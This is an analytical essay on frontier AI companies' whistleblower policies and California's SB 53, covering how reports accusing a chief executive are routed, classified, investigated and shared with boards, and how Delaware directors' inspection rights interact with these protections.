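AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside experts and given the company its findings. It judged that the 2026 version significantly or partially addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the findings. AIWI called the 2026 policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published, and Drew wrote in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that it could pressure other companies to follow.

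AIWI also found, and the policy's text confirms, that it has no separate escalation process for misconduct involving senior leadership and no commitment to report to officers and directors every quarter. SB 53 excuses the company from sharing a report with the leader accused in it but does not require another route for that report, so AIWI overstates the law when it lists the separate process among the Act's "specific" requirements. OpenAI could comply without adding a separate process, although the gap would make it harder to argue that its internal process is "reasonable", as the Act requires.

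The missing quarterly commitment probably matters less than it seems to, because the Act's quarterly duty and its exception for accused leaders apply whether or not the company repeats them in its policy for employees. But an employee who reads only OpenAI's policy would not learn that the board must eventually see her report, or that the company may withhold it from the person she accuses.

### Anthropic's default recipient

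Anthropic names particular senior people to receive reports, while OpenAI relies on a compliance team. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks, promised staff a way to anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, if the company might have broken the policy.

In December 2025 Anthropic published the rules for that process. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), someone can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside vendor's reporting tool. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. If it concerns that officer's behaviour, it goes to Anthropic's President instead.

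This redirect is more specific than anything in OpenAI's policy. The reporter knows in advance that the usual recipient, the Responsible Scaling Officer, will not receive a report about himself, and knows who will. But the redirect applies only to reports that accuse that officer. AIWI's account mentions no equivalent for the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so a report about him alone would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A report that accused both men, for example over a release they had approved together, would go to the President, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister.

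The people in these positions have close ties. Sam McCandlish was Responsible Scaling Officer before Kaplan. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a company initially made up of seven Anthropic co-founders, including McCandlish, Kaplan, and Dario and Daniela Amodei, will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters after Anthropic's stock-market listing.

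A co-founder may be better placed than an ordinary compliance officer to confront the chief executive, because he has his own standing in the company and probably enough money to survive losing his job. But he has also worked with the chief executive for years, has a large fortune tied to the company, and may have taken part in the decision being reported. An employee deciding whether to trust him with a report would reasonably give these conflicts more weight than his independence.

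### The 2024 forum exchange

Anthropic employees had discussed this problem in public well before the company published its policy. In 2024 an Anthropic co-founder mentioned the anonymous reporting line on an online forum, and a reader asked how it worked. An employee answered that they would find the internal link, read a two-page policy and write a report on an outside platform, which would issue a password for later messages. The employee had just followed the link to check, but did not submit a report.

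The employee explained that the report would go to McCandlish by default. A reporter who had concerns about him or did not trust him to handle the matter could escalate it to the board of directors, where Daniela Amodei was responsible for such reports.

Another reader replied that they would want a way to reach a board member other than Dario or Daniela Amodei, in case the concern was about the chief executive. The employee accepted that contacting Daniela about Dario "might be uncomfortable", although they thought it would be fine. The employee said that if they had to raise such a concern that day, they would email a different board member, and offered to suggest adding that option to the policy.

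The reader then asked whether any director was independent enough of the Amodeis to judge a complaint about them fairly. Someone else listed directors whom Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that appoints some of the board) and an investor had apparently chosen, but could not tell how much the Amodeis had influenced the choice. The employee thought personal incentives were an unhelpful way to predict how a board would behave, and would have been comfortable taking any concern they could imagine directly to either Amodei.

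One employee's informal comments are good evidence of how the route looked to someone who could read the policy, but they do not establish what Anthropic would do with a real report. They also show the route's weakness, since the employee's own solution was to go around the written procedure. That might work for a confident employee with good relationships at the top of the company, but the people who most need an anonymous channel would not feel comfortable raising the matter in person.

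The December 2025 policy did not clearly fix this. In 2024 the alternative recipient was the board, with Daniela Amodei as its contact, and in the later policy it was Amodei herself, as President. The condition for using the alternative may also have become stricter. In 2024 it was enough to distrust the Responsible Scaling Officer, whereas AIWI describes the later policy as redirecting reports that relate to his behaviour.

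### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic changed the policy again in February 2026. Whistleblowers may now choose among several named senior leaders, and the board receives quarterly updates. The published version redacts the leaders' names.

Letting employees choose who receives a report is a sensible response to the problem in the forum exchange. An employee who suspects that one leader is too close to the chief executive can pick another without explaining why or convincing the handling staff that there is a conflict. Whether this helps when the chief executive is the one accused depends on who is on the list. If it includes an independent director, the report can reach the board without passing through anyone who works for the chief executive. If it includes only executives, the employee can only choose among the chief executive's colleagues. Employees can presumably see the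 names, but nobody outside the company can check them.

The quarterly updates are better than a statement that the company "may" inform the board. But the revised policy does not explicitly exclude a director whom a report accuses. On a literal reading, a chief executive who sits on the board, as Dario Amodei has, receives the update. SB 53 would excuse Anthropic from showing him a covered report that accuses him, and the company may in practice remove it from his copy. The update could also be a short summary with no details of individual cases, although he could learn a good deal from even a line such as "one report about a release decision, under investigation".

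### Which reports Anthropic's policy covers

Anthropic's published policy covers only violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, AIWI noted that Anthropic had other policies, not yet public, that covered other misconduct and violations of law.

Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as voluntary on its Transparency Hub (updated 23 July 2026). This limit matters more since SB 53 took effect, because the Act makes it a violation for Anthropic to break its Frontier Compliance Framework, which the reporting policy does not cover.

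The Frontier Compliance Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy both deal with chemical and biological weapons and with AI systems that act against their developer's intentions, so a failure to run a promised weapons test might well break both. But the Hub lists cyber offence and harmful manipulation as subjects of the framework, and not among the risks for which the Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds. An engineer who believes that the chief executive hid a failed cyber test might therefore have a good report under SB 53 that does not fit Anthropic's published policy.

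The Hub lists three ways for employees to raise safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of Anthropic's services, a forum for general suggestions, and the anonymous channel for violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. None of the descriptions mentions SB 53 or reports about leaders. If the Act covers Anthropic, the company must have an anonymous channel for SB 53 reports, and it may use the Responsible Scaling Policy channel for them. But its published material doesn't show whether the choice of recipients applies to those reports too.

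### What Google, Meta and xAI disclose

The other large developers publish much less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared their disclosures in *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

Google's public Code of Conduct describes where employees and outside workers can take concerns, and it prohibits retaliation. Google DeepMind told the institute that the Code counts as a public whistleblowing policy and that the company also has several internal ones. The institute did not accept the Code as a whistleblowing policy, which seems right because a general code rarely explains what happens to a report after someone makes it.

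Meta's Code of Conduct also describes reporting channels and investigations, and the company links to an integrity line. The Code refers to a separate Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, but the institute could not find a public copy. Any rule about accused executives would most likely be in that policy. When Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, whether they would publish their AI whistleblowing policies, neither answered.

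xAI has said that its employees can raise "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies. For an employee who wants to accuse the person in charge, a route outside the company has obvious advantages. But a misleading safety report is seldom an imminent threat, and the statement does not explain what happens to a report made inside the company.

This comparison of eight companies does not include Microsoft. Like Alphabet and Meta, Microsoft is a listed company, so it must have an audit-committee procedure for complaints, but the requirement covers only complaints about accounting and auditing.

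### What the companies told the Future of Life Institute

Some companies that publish little answered detailed questions privately, and the Future of Life Institute later released the answers. Asked about investigations of senior management, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all chose the strongest of the three available answers, which was that their whistleblowing staff can begin and conduct investigations independently, including those of senior management, and can hire outside experts without approval. Meta's answers are not among those released.

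If these answers are accurate, a compliance officer at any of the four companies could start investigating the chief executive without his permission. This is useful, but it does not amount to a carve-out, because the question did not cover whether the accused would see the report or who would decide the outcome. OpenAI's staff, for example, could begin an investigation without approval but still have to agree the result with "the appropriate manager".

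The companies also answered only by ticking options on a form. No option fitted a company whose staff could freely investigate anyone except the chief executive, and such a company would probably have chosen one of the stronger options. No company had to give an example of a senior executive it had investigated.

Two of OpenAI's answers raise further doubts:

- **Reports to the board.** OpenAI said that its policy lets whistleblowers submit reports to a board member or board committee. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 version lists one. Both present their lists as examples, so the answer may be true, but employees could not have learned of this option from the list.
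- **Outside experts.** OpenAI said that its staff could engage outside expertise without approval. When a later question asked how they get technical help, it selected only the authority to consult AI experts inside the company, and did not select a budget for outside ones. It may have had outside lawyers in mind when it answered the earlier question. For a report about a failed weapons test, though, the investigator needs someone who understands the test and does not work for the accused.

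Google DeepMind gave the most reassuring answers. It said that reporters can go to a board member or committee, a dedicated ethics officer or an independent third party, among others, and can escalate a case both internally and to regulators if the company misses its deadlines. It also said it has a budget for outside AI experts. A reporter with these options could avoid every executive in the company. However, the company has not published a policy that would let employees or outsiders check the details.

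xAI's answers were the weakest. It listed managers, the legal department, personnel staff and public authorities as possible recipients, and no one on the board. It gave its compliance or legal department responsibility for overseeing the system, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind also listed the board or its audit committee. Its policy covered only violations of law, although since January 2026 that should include a breach of the company's own SB 53 framework.

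xAI was also the only one of the four to say that it protects outside disclosures only under limited conditions. The form offered "Management or board implicated" as one such condition. xAI did not select it, and chose only reports to a competent regulator. So under the policy xAI described, an employee who wanted to accuse Elon Musk could go to staff who worked for him or to the government.

These answers are from 2025 and may be out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic have since changed their policies, and xAI has become part of SpaceX, whose rules may now apply. The Future of Life Institute published a newer edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies completed the index's survey and that xAI was one of the four that did not respond.

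### How much to infer from a missing rule

A company can keep reports from an accused chief executive without saying so in its policy for employees. The rule might be in a confidential manual for investigators, a board resolution or a standing agreement with a law firm. AIWI makes this point about OpenAI and planned to ask the company about practices that the policy does not mention. That no company has published a carve-out is therefore weak evidence that none has one.

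Companies have good reason to keep the operational details private, because a chief executive who knows exactly which lawyer the compliance team will call, and when, is more likely to notice that an investigation has begun. This does not justify hiding the rule itself. A company could publish one sentence saying that any report about the chief executive goes only to the independent directors, without revealing anything useful to the chief executive.

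An unpublished rule also helps the reporter less, because she has to decide whether to use the channel before she can find out how the company will treat her report. If she assumes the worst, she may stay silent or report elsewhere. AIWI warns that well-informed employees may avoid OpenAI's channel for this reason, especially if they want to report senior leaders. And if the practice is only a habit of the current compliance team, the chief executive can change it by replacing the team's members.

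AIWI has campaigned for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. Its founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

The table shows what each company has written or said about reports that accuse a leader. "None disclosed" means only that the company has not publicly described a rule for such reports.

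| Company and date | Stated carve-out | Alternative recipient | Notice to the board | Reporter's choice of recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2026 | None disclosed | None specified for accused leaders | Discretionary | Managers and several staff teams; no board member listed |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Only for the Responsible Scaling Officer | The President | None disclosed | None disclosed beyond the redirect |
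| Anthropic, February 2026 | No written exclusion of an accused director | Another leader on the list | Quarterly updates | Named senior leaders, with the names redacted |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 survey | None disclosed | Board member or committee, ethics officer or third party | Board or audit committee shares oversight | Wide, according to the company |
| Meta, 2025 | None disclosed; policy not public | None disclosed | None disclosed | Channels listed in its Code of Conduct |
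| xAI, 2025 survey | None disclosed | A public authority | None disclosed | Managers, legal or personnel staff |

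## When the accused appoints the staff who handle the report

A carve-out keeps a report from the officers and directors it accuses, but the first people to read the report are usually employees whose jobs depend on the chief executive. The text of Section 1107.1 on FindLaw has no rule about who receives, sorts or investigates reports.

The engineer reports that the chief executive kept a failed biological-weapons test out of a published document. Before the report reaches the board, staff have to receive it, classify it, check for conflicts of interest, gather evidence and write a summary. The chief executive could find out about the report or influence how it is handled at any of these steps.

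### Receipt

The engineer submits her report through a web form run by an outside vendor, whose system alerts a list of people that someone at the company chose long before. If the general counsel is on the list, one of the chief executive's closest colleagues knows about the accusation within minutes. If only a compliance officer is on it, that officer decides whom to tell next.

The chief executive may have asked, for good reasons, to hear at once about any serious safety problem. Staff who follow that instruction will take the report to him unless one of them considers whom it accuses. SB 53 doesn't forbid this. It prohibits retaliation against the engineer but, as LawAI points out, doesn't specify how a company must keep internal reports confidential.

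### Classification

The compliance officer next classifies the report. Legally, the classification should not affect the exception, which depends on what the employee "has alleged". If the engineer accuses the chief executive of wrongdoing, the exception applies even if the officer logs her report as a policy disagreement.

The label matters because whoever prepares the distribution list works from the log. If the log doesn't show that a report accuses a leader, nobody will think to leave him off the list. California's carve-out then has no effect, and because it is an exception and not a ban, nobody has to explain why. The same mistake would probably violate Connecticut's ban.

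This can happen without bad faith. Suppose the engineer writes that the model failed its weapons test, that leadership left the result out of the public report, and that she thinks this was wrong. The compliance officer trained as an auditor and can't judge the test, so the officer asks the head of testing and the manager who ran the release. They say that the team ran the test with the safeguards switched off, the released model refuses such requests, and details of weapons tests don't belong in a public document. All of this may be true, but it doesn't answer the engineer's complaint that the company published a misleading report. The officer logs the complaint as a disagreement because the explanation sounds like a considered decision that one employee dislikes.

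OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has a separate track for safety concerns that could lead to the same mistake. Compliance consults experts who may have helped decide to omit the test. Because OpenAI does not treat the review as a formal investigation, nobody has to read the chief executive's messages to find out what he ordered.

The policy may also affect how an engineer words her report. OpenAI tells staff that safety concerns are often best raised through normal business channels. It asks them to consider whether a decision was made with good intent and sound reasoning, and reminds them that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. This is decent advice for a research laboratory, but a cautious engineer who follows it may write "I'm worried about how we made this decision" when she means "he told us to hide the result", and the vaguer wording is much easier to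 log as a disagreement.

Choosing the misconduct category does not guarantee an investigation either. At OpenAI, an investigation team takes the lead if a report contains a "credible allegation" of a potential violation, and staff might not be able to pursue a report that is too vague. *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012) found that heads of internal audit considered anonymous reports significantly less credible than named ones. They also found reports that someone had exploited substantial weaknesses in internal controls less credible, but allocated more resources to investigating them.

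The chief executive can influence classification without seeing the report. He may have approved the categories. The general counsel might also ask him, without mentioning a report, whether the company had considered publishing the test result. If he answered "yes, we discussed it at length," the general counsel would then have a reason to close the file.

The label can also keep the report from directors who should see it. The quarterly duty covers everything that employees submit through the process the Act requires, so the six directors other than the chief executive should receive the engineer's report whatever its label. But a company might keep SB 53 reports in one queue and safety disagreements in another, and send the board only the SB 53 reports. That would breach the quarterly duty and leave the directors who could question the chief executive unaware that anyone had accused him.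 Few people outside the compliance team would be able to notice the omission.

The engineer may notice the error when she reads her first monthly update. If the update says that Compliance has closed the matter as a business decision, she can write back that she is accusing the chief executive of breaking the law, or she can go to the Attorney General. An update that says only "under review" would not help her notice the error.

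### The conflict check

Staff now have to decide who can investigate fairly. Corporate Compliance Insights' *When Misconduct Reaches C-Suite, Who Investigates?* warns that an internal team may have a real or perceived conflict of interest when a report implicates senior executives, directors or anyone with authority over compliance. An accused chief executive belongs to all of these groups. Checking only whether the investigator took part in the events would miss this conflict, because an investigator who had nothing to do with the weapons test still works for the chief executive.

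According to press reports summarized in *The Real Happy Marriage Between GC and Compliance Officer*, Walmart's general counsel and a few other executives received signs of a vast bribery scheme in Mexico and transferred the investigation to the general counsel of the Mexican business, who was alleged to have authorized the bribes.

SB 53 doesn't require a conflict check. OpenAI describes one, but only for misconduct reports, so a report that staff classify as a safety concern may never get it. Murphy and Hitchcock (2026) say in *Investigating the C-Suite* that the board should normally delegate an investigation of a senior executive to its audit committee, particularly if the committee's members are independent. They also list the chief executive and the general counsel among those who could be responsible for the investigation. That may work when the accused is the finance chief, but not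 when he is the chief executive.

A compliance officer who spots the conflict may still need approval to hire an outside law firm. The chief executive could infer from the request that something serious has happened, and he could refuse the money or suggest a firm he knows. She also cannot keep the report from the general counsel for long, because of the quarterly duty.

### Whom the company's lawyers serve

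A company lawyer's client is the company under both Rule 1.13 in the State Bar of California's *Chapter 1. Lawyer-Client Relationship* and the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* (2022), a model that states can adapt. The general counsel therefore represents neither the engineer nor the chief executive personally, unless the lawyer separately agrees to do so. But a company can act only through people, and the chief executive usually gives its lawyers their instructions.

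California's rule deals with this by requiring lawyers to go over an executive's head in some cases. The duty has three conditions:

1. The lawyer knows that someone in the company is acting, intends to act or refuses to act in a certain way.
2. The lawyer knows, or reasonably should know, that this violates a legal obligation to the company or a law for which the company could be held responsible.
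3. The lawyer knows, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to injure the company substantially.

The lawyer must then refer the matter to a higher authority unless he or she reasonably believes the company's interests do not require it. If the circumstances warrant, the lawyer must go to the company's highest authority. The D.C. Bar explains in comments on its own version that this is ordinarily the board, although the law may sometimes give the role to the independent directors.

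An order to hide a failed weapons test seems to warrant referral. Hinshaw's *Joanna Storey Authors BASF Blog Post* (2020) summarizes Storey's argument that California's rule likely requires a lawyer to report an instruction to "bury the evidence". The state's previous rule only permitted lawyers to report it.

The first condition is hard to meet because a lawyer who has read an anonymous accusation doesn't yet *know* that the chief executive gave the order, and may not know until someone investigates. The way the report is classified therefore matters here as well. Under the rule's comments, lawyers must ordinarily accept the company's decisions on policy and operations, "including ones entailing serious risk". If Compliance has closed the engineer's report as a policy decision, the lawyer may never learn the facts that would create a duty to refer it. The comments do allow a lawyer to take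 an important matter to the board voluntarily.

The rule also does not require lawyers to keep an accusation from the accused. Under its comments, a lawyer may sometimes ask the accused to reconsider, for example if he has innocently misunderstood the law. A general counsel might therefore act properly by first urging the chief executive to correct the published report, even though the conversation would reveal that someone had complained. If the case is serious or urgent enough, the lawyer may need to go to the board without speaking to him.

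The rules differ on what happens if the board refuses to act. The American Bar Association's model rule permits a lawyer to disclose confidential information outside the company in limited circumstances, but not if the company engaged that lawyer to investigate the alleged violation. California's rule doesn't permit such disclosure. Lawyers there must protect the company's confidences and may have to resign. Both rules offer some protection against a chief executive who dismisses a lawyer for referring the matter upwards, because the lawyer must then do what he or she reasonably believes necessary to ensure that the company's highest authority learns of the dismissal.

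A junior lawyer can report a matter to superiors and never learn how far up it went. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* describes an in-house lawyer who reported potential fraud against the federal government to the general counsel and the chief compliance officer, and did not know whether anyone had told the board. Compliance officers who are not lawyers have no such professional duty to pass matters up.

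A lawyer's shares in the company can also create a conflict of interest. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Formal Opinion Interim No. 21-0003 (Ethics of In-House Counsel) (Reissued)* (2025) says this can happen if there is a significant risk that the shares will materially limit the lawyer's work for the company. Its example is a lawyer advising on a merger. Advising on an accusation that could delay a major release just before a stock-market listing seems comparable. If the conflict prevents the lawyer from advising competently, or the company refuses to consent to it, a lawyer without the conflict must take over.

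### Gathering the evidence

The investigator needs the test results, the drafts of the published report and the chief executive's messages. It is safest to copy the messages before interviewing anyone, because each interview is another chance for the chief executive to hear about the investigation.

The accused might hear about the report even if it is withheld from him. Companies often preserve evidence by telling people not to delete anything, which would alert him. Copying his mailbox from the server avoids that notice, but the security staff who would do it also work for him. Once he knows, he could delete messages from his own phone, speak to witnesses before the investigator does, or write a memo presenting the omission as a security redaction.

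SB 53 does not prohibit staff from tipping off the accused or require them to collect evidence in any particular order. It gives investigators less certain protection than reporters. Section 1107.1 protects covered employees who disclose certain information, whereas OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who takes part in an investigation. An investigator might count as a covered employee if handling safety reports is "addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, but this is unclear from the Act.

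### The summary for the board

Finally, someone has to decide what the directors will read. The section requires the company to share the "disclosures and responses" themselves, although Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that they must share "summaries" of reports and responses each quarter.

The board may not learn of the accusation if it receives a summary instead of the original report. In the original, the six other directors would read that the chief executive ordered staff to hide a failed weapons test. An accurate summary might say only, "One employee questioned the contents of a model report. Compliance reviewed the matter with experts and closed it." A company could reasonably argue that a full and fair summary satisfies the Act, and a summary may help to conceal who wrote the report.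 But sending the directors a summary that omits the accusation does not share the disclosure in any useful sense.

If the chief executive reviews the board's papers before a meeting, he could learn of the report from the draft and ask for gentler wording. The carve-out gives staff a reason to withhold the draft from him, but the Act does not prohibit him from editing it.

### Evidence on reporting lines and pay

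Little research tests the assumption that staff would treat a senior executive's case more firmly if they reported to the board, and the best-known experiment produced nearly the opposite result. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition*, asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess fraud risk, and compared those reporting to the audit committee with those reporting to management. The auditors felt more personally threatened when they reported high risk to the committee, and this led them to lower their assessments. One plausible explanation is that telling the committee about a serious problem puts an auditor at risk from managers who would rather have heard first.

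Career prospects may influence internal auditors' judgement more than the formal reporting line does. *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground* (2018) gave 79 experienced internal auditors a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment. The reporting line made no significant difference to the auditors' risk assessments unless the company used internal audit as a training ground for management jobs. When it did, their assessments moved towards management's preferences.

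*Executive Lawyers* (Morse, Wang and Wu, 2016) compared executive lawyers hired from law firms with those hired from other companies. Lawyers hired on pay that depended heavily on the share price monitored less and prevented 25 percent fewer breaches than a typical executive lawyer, although the study found that they did not compromise compliance. This is relevant to AI companies that pay their senior lawyers largely in stock.

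None of these studies tested what staff do when a report accuses the chief executive. Two used hypothetical cases with internal auditors, whose job differs from a compliance officer's, and the third examined lawyers' monitoring in general. The studies give reason to doubt that changing the organization chart would be enough, but they can't show how often staff protect an accused leader.

In a survey published by Corporate Compliance Insights, compliance officers who reported to the legal department were more than twice as likely as those in other common arrangements to call their reporting structure ineffective. Those who reported to the chief executive or the board were the most satisfied. Reporting to the chief executive probably helps in most cases, since few people can overrule him, but it is the worst arrangement when he is the one accused.

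An older survey of 129 chief internal auditors at US manufacturers, *Whistle‐blowing to internal auditors*, found that auditors received more complaints where the audit committee took part in decisions to dismiss the chief internal auditor. Employees may trust an auditor more if management cannot dismiss the auditor on its own. Another possible explanation is that well-run companies both involve the committee and encourage complaints.

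### Why staff may keep the report from him anyway

Most staff who handle reports have good reasons not to leak them. A compliance officer who passes an accusation to the person accused may lose her job if the board finds out, and would struggle to find another in a profession that depends on discretion. A lawyer who puts the chief executive's interests ahead of the company's also risks professional discipline. If the chief executive later punishes the engineer who reported him, the person who told him about the report could become a witness in her lawsuit.

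The chief executive also takes a risk, because he has to ask someone for the report and that person then knows he asked. An innocent chief executive has little reason to ask, and a guilty one would be giving a subordinate evidence against himself.

An outside hotline vendor strengthens these deterrents by keeping the engineer's original words and the date she submitted them. If staff relabel her report in the company's own system, a director, court or state official could later compare the label with what she wrote. This protection depends on the contract, because the company is the vendor's customer and may control who can see or delete the files.

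These deterrents work best against a deliberate leak. They are much less effective against a compliance officer who sincerely believes the engineer has lost an argument about policy. That officer has no reason to fear exposure, and nobody will check the vendor's record unless they already suspect a mistake.

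## When the accused sits on the board

Suppose the handling staff correctly log the engineer's report as an accusation against the chief executive and deliver it verbatim to the six other directors without telling him. If he asks for the report as an officer, the compliance officer can refuse. But the chief executive is also the seventh director, and corporate law, independently of SB 53, gives directors a right to company information.

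### What a director can demand to see

Directors' rights depend mainly on where a company is incorporated, which is often not where it has its offices. As of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta were all Delaware corporations, although Meta had reportedly considered reincorporating in Texas. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

Delaware directors have this right under both a statute and a line of court decisions. Section 220(d) of the state's General Corporation Law lets a director inspect books and records "for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position as a director". A director with such a purpose has "virtually unfettered" access, at least equal to that of the other directors, according to Manwaring (2016), in *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?*

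The leading decision is *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* (Laster, 2013), from Delaware's Court of Chancery. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of its largest shareholder. In March 2013 he asked what the board was planning and was told that nothing was planned. The day before the board voted, he received more than 400 pages of documents about a deal to transfer a Miami Beach hotel to companies another director controlled. The other directors approved the deal, Kalisman sued, and the company tried to withhold its lawyers' advice from him.

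Vice Chancellor Laster ordered the company to produce the legal advice given before the vote. Attorney-client privilege normally lets a company keep such advice confidential, but Delaware treats every director as a joint client of the company's lawyers. A company generally cannot choose which directors receive information it gives the board.

An accused chief executive can use this right without knowing that anyone has accused him. He could ask the general counsel every quarter for everything employees have filed through the SB 53 channel. The request has an obvious proper purpose because overseeing safety is part of a director's job. If the other six directors have the engineer's report, he can ordinarily demand it too. If California's carve-out only removes a duty to share, as its wording suggests, the company can't use it as a ground to refuse him.

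The company could argue that the accused director wants the information to find out who accused him, but it would have to prove this. Laster held that fear of misuse is not a reason to withhold information from a director, since the company can sue him if he misuses it. "Concrete evidence" of an improper plan might change the result. A message in which the chief executive asks the head of security to identify the reporter would be good evidence, but a general belief that accused executives retaliate would not.

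The staff who handle a report cannot decide on the board's behalf to withhold it from an accused director. In litigation over WeWork in 2020, Chancellor Bouchard held that management cannot on its own stop a director from obtaining the company's privileged information. That ruling helped directors who were opposing management, but the same rule would help an accused chief executive against a compliance officer who withheld a report without the board's backing.

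Delaware amended section 220 in March 2025. The law now specifies the core documents a company must produce and allows reasonable restrictions on their disclosure and use (Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella, 2025). The changes mainly target shareholders' demands. Even if they also narrow what a director can demand under the statute, he could still rely on the separate right the courts have recognized.

### How the other directors can refuse

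Laster listed three limits on a director's access to privileged information:

1. The director may have agreed in advance not to receive it. A company could put such a term in the chief executive's contract, although courts have not settled how much of this right a director can sign away.
2. The board may have appointed a special committee without him, "openly" and with his knowledge. The committee can hire its own lawyers and keep its communications with them from him.
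3. He and the company may have become so opposed on the matter that he can no longer reasonably expect the board's lawyers to be his lawyers too. The courts call this "sufficient adversity".

Later decisions have kept these limits. In a case about a committee formed to negotiate with a controlling shareholder, the court gave a director affiliated with that shareholder most of the information he wanted, but not the committee's communications with its lawyers, according to National Law Review's *Delaware Chancery Reiterates Directors' Right to Access Corporation Information*. The law firm McCarter & English's summary, *Corporate Directors and Their Designating Stockholders Are Reaffirmed as Joint Clients*, adds that the company must notify the director that their interests are adverse.

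The requirement of openness is a problem when an investigation needs to begin without the chief executive's knowledge, because he learns that somebody has accused him as soon as the board announces a committee to investigate him. A standing committee would avoid this. If the board had already decided, with his vote, that its audit committee would handle every accusation against an officer, he would know that the committee existed but not that it had received an accusation. This probably satisfies Delaware's requirement, although the *Kalisman* ruling concerned a committee formed for a particular purpose.

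These limits were also designed for legal advice, and the engineer's report is not legal advice. She wrote it herself and submitted it through a web form. The committee can be more confident of withholding its lawyers' analysis and interview notes than of withholding the original report. A court would probably let it withhold the report during the investigation too, because giving it to the accused could defeat the purpose of having a committee, but the board cannot be certain.

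The other directors should not lie to the chief executive in the meantime. Because Morgans had misled Kalisman, Laster refused to treat Kalisman as an adversary from the date when tensions began, and the company lost the privilege for that period. If the chief executive asks whether anyone has accused him, a director who answers "no" could weaken the company's later case for withholding documents. The director can decline to answer, but the chief executive may guess why.

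Protection may also end with the investigation. Laster left open how often a committee must update the other directors and how long it can withhold its information after finishing its work. An accused chief executive who stays on the board might therefore ask for the file a year later, when the engineer who reported him still works for him.

Dismissing him as chief executive may not solve this problem. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company can dismiss an officer, but generally only the shareholders can remove a director. Unless his contract requires him to resign from the board, he could lose his job and still demand information as a director. His position is much weaker once he has left the board. The law firm Katten describes a case in which the court refused an alleged former director any right to inspect the company's records.

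### Whether a state labour law overrides the right

SB 53 probably does not override a director's right to information. Section 1107.1 does not mention directors' inspection rights, and a company can obey both laws by giving the accused director the report when he asks. Section 1602 of California's Corporations Code gives directors an "absolute right" to inspect company records and extends it to out-of-state companies with their main office in California. If legislators had wanted SB 53 to displace such a strong right, they would probably have said so in the law.

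The retaliation rules may still help the company. A court could reasonably order it to remove the reporter's name from the report, or to withhold the report until investigators have secured the evidence. The director would still get what he needs to oversee the company.

Connecticut law creates a conflict because it forbids the company to share a covered report with the accused director. The director would rely on the internal affairs doctrine, under which courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes between a company and its directors. The company would reply that the ban regulates how employers handle workers' complaints, and that a state can do so wherever the employer is incorporated.

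The company has the better argument because the ban covers a narrow class of documents, every unaccused director can still read them, and Delaware law does not let directors make a company break other states' valid laws. A Delaware judge could also avoid the conflict by finding that a director has no proper purpose in demanding a document the company cannot lawfully give him. But the ban is so recent that companies cannot yet rely on a court ruling.

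SpaceX is incorporated in Texas. Texas also lets directors inspect records for a purpose related to their role, but its courts do not have to follow Delaware's limits on that right. The legal question may hardly matter at SpaceX, because Elon Musk controls the votes.

### Recusal, quorum and executive sessions

Recusal means that a director withdraws from discussing and deciding a matter in which he or she has a personal interest. SB 53's carve-out does not require recusal. An accused chief executive who never receives the whistleblower's report could still vote on the compliance budget, or on who chairs the committee investigating him. If he will not withdraw from a decision, the other directors can give that decision to a committee that excludes him.

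Delaware's 2025 law created a safe harbour for certain transactions in which directors or officers have an interest, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *Overview of the DGCL’s Newly-Enacted Safe Harbor Procedures and Books and Records* (2025) explains. The law offers little guidance on a report that accuses a director of hiding a failed weapons test, because the accusation is not a transaction.

Recusal can leave too few directors to act. By default, a Delaware board needs a quorum, a majority of its members, so a board of seven needs four present. Suppose the engineer attaches the minutes showing that the three members of the safety committee also approved the misleading report. If those three and the chief executive all leave the room, three directors remain, one short of a quorum. Delaware law generally counts directors with a conflict towards the quorum, but only if they attend, so the accused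 would hear the discussion. The board can avoid this by giving a committee authority over such cases before one arises.

Executive sessions are the parts of a board meeting that directors hold without management. US stock exchanges require listed companies to hold them regularly. They are most useful when they are routine, such as after every board meeting, because the chief executive then learns nothing from one more session. If the independent directors have not met alone for two years, he will want to know why they have started.

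### How the chief executive could find out anyway

An accused director may realize he has been reported if he notices a gap in his quarterly papers. If the compliance team numbers its reports and his copy goes from 11 to 13, he can guess that number 12 concerns him. Removing the numbers doesn't help if another director mentions "all three reports" at the meeting and he has received two. It is safer to send the accusation separately and leave it out of everyone's ordinary papers. The staff also have to keep it out of the minutes he receives.

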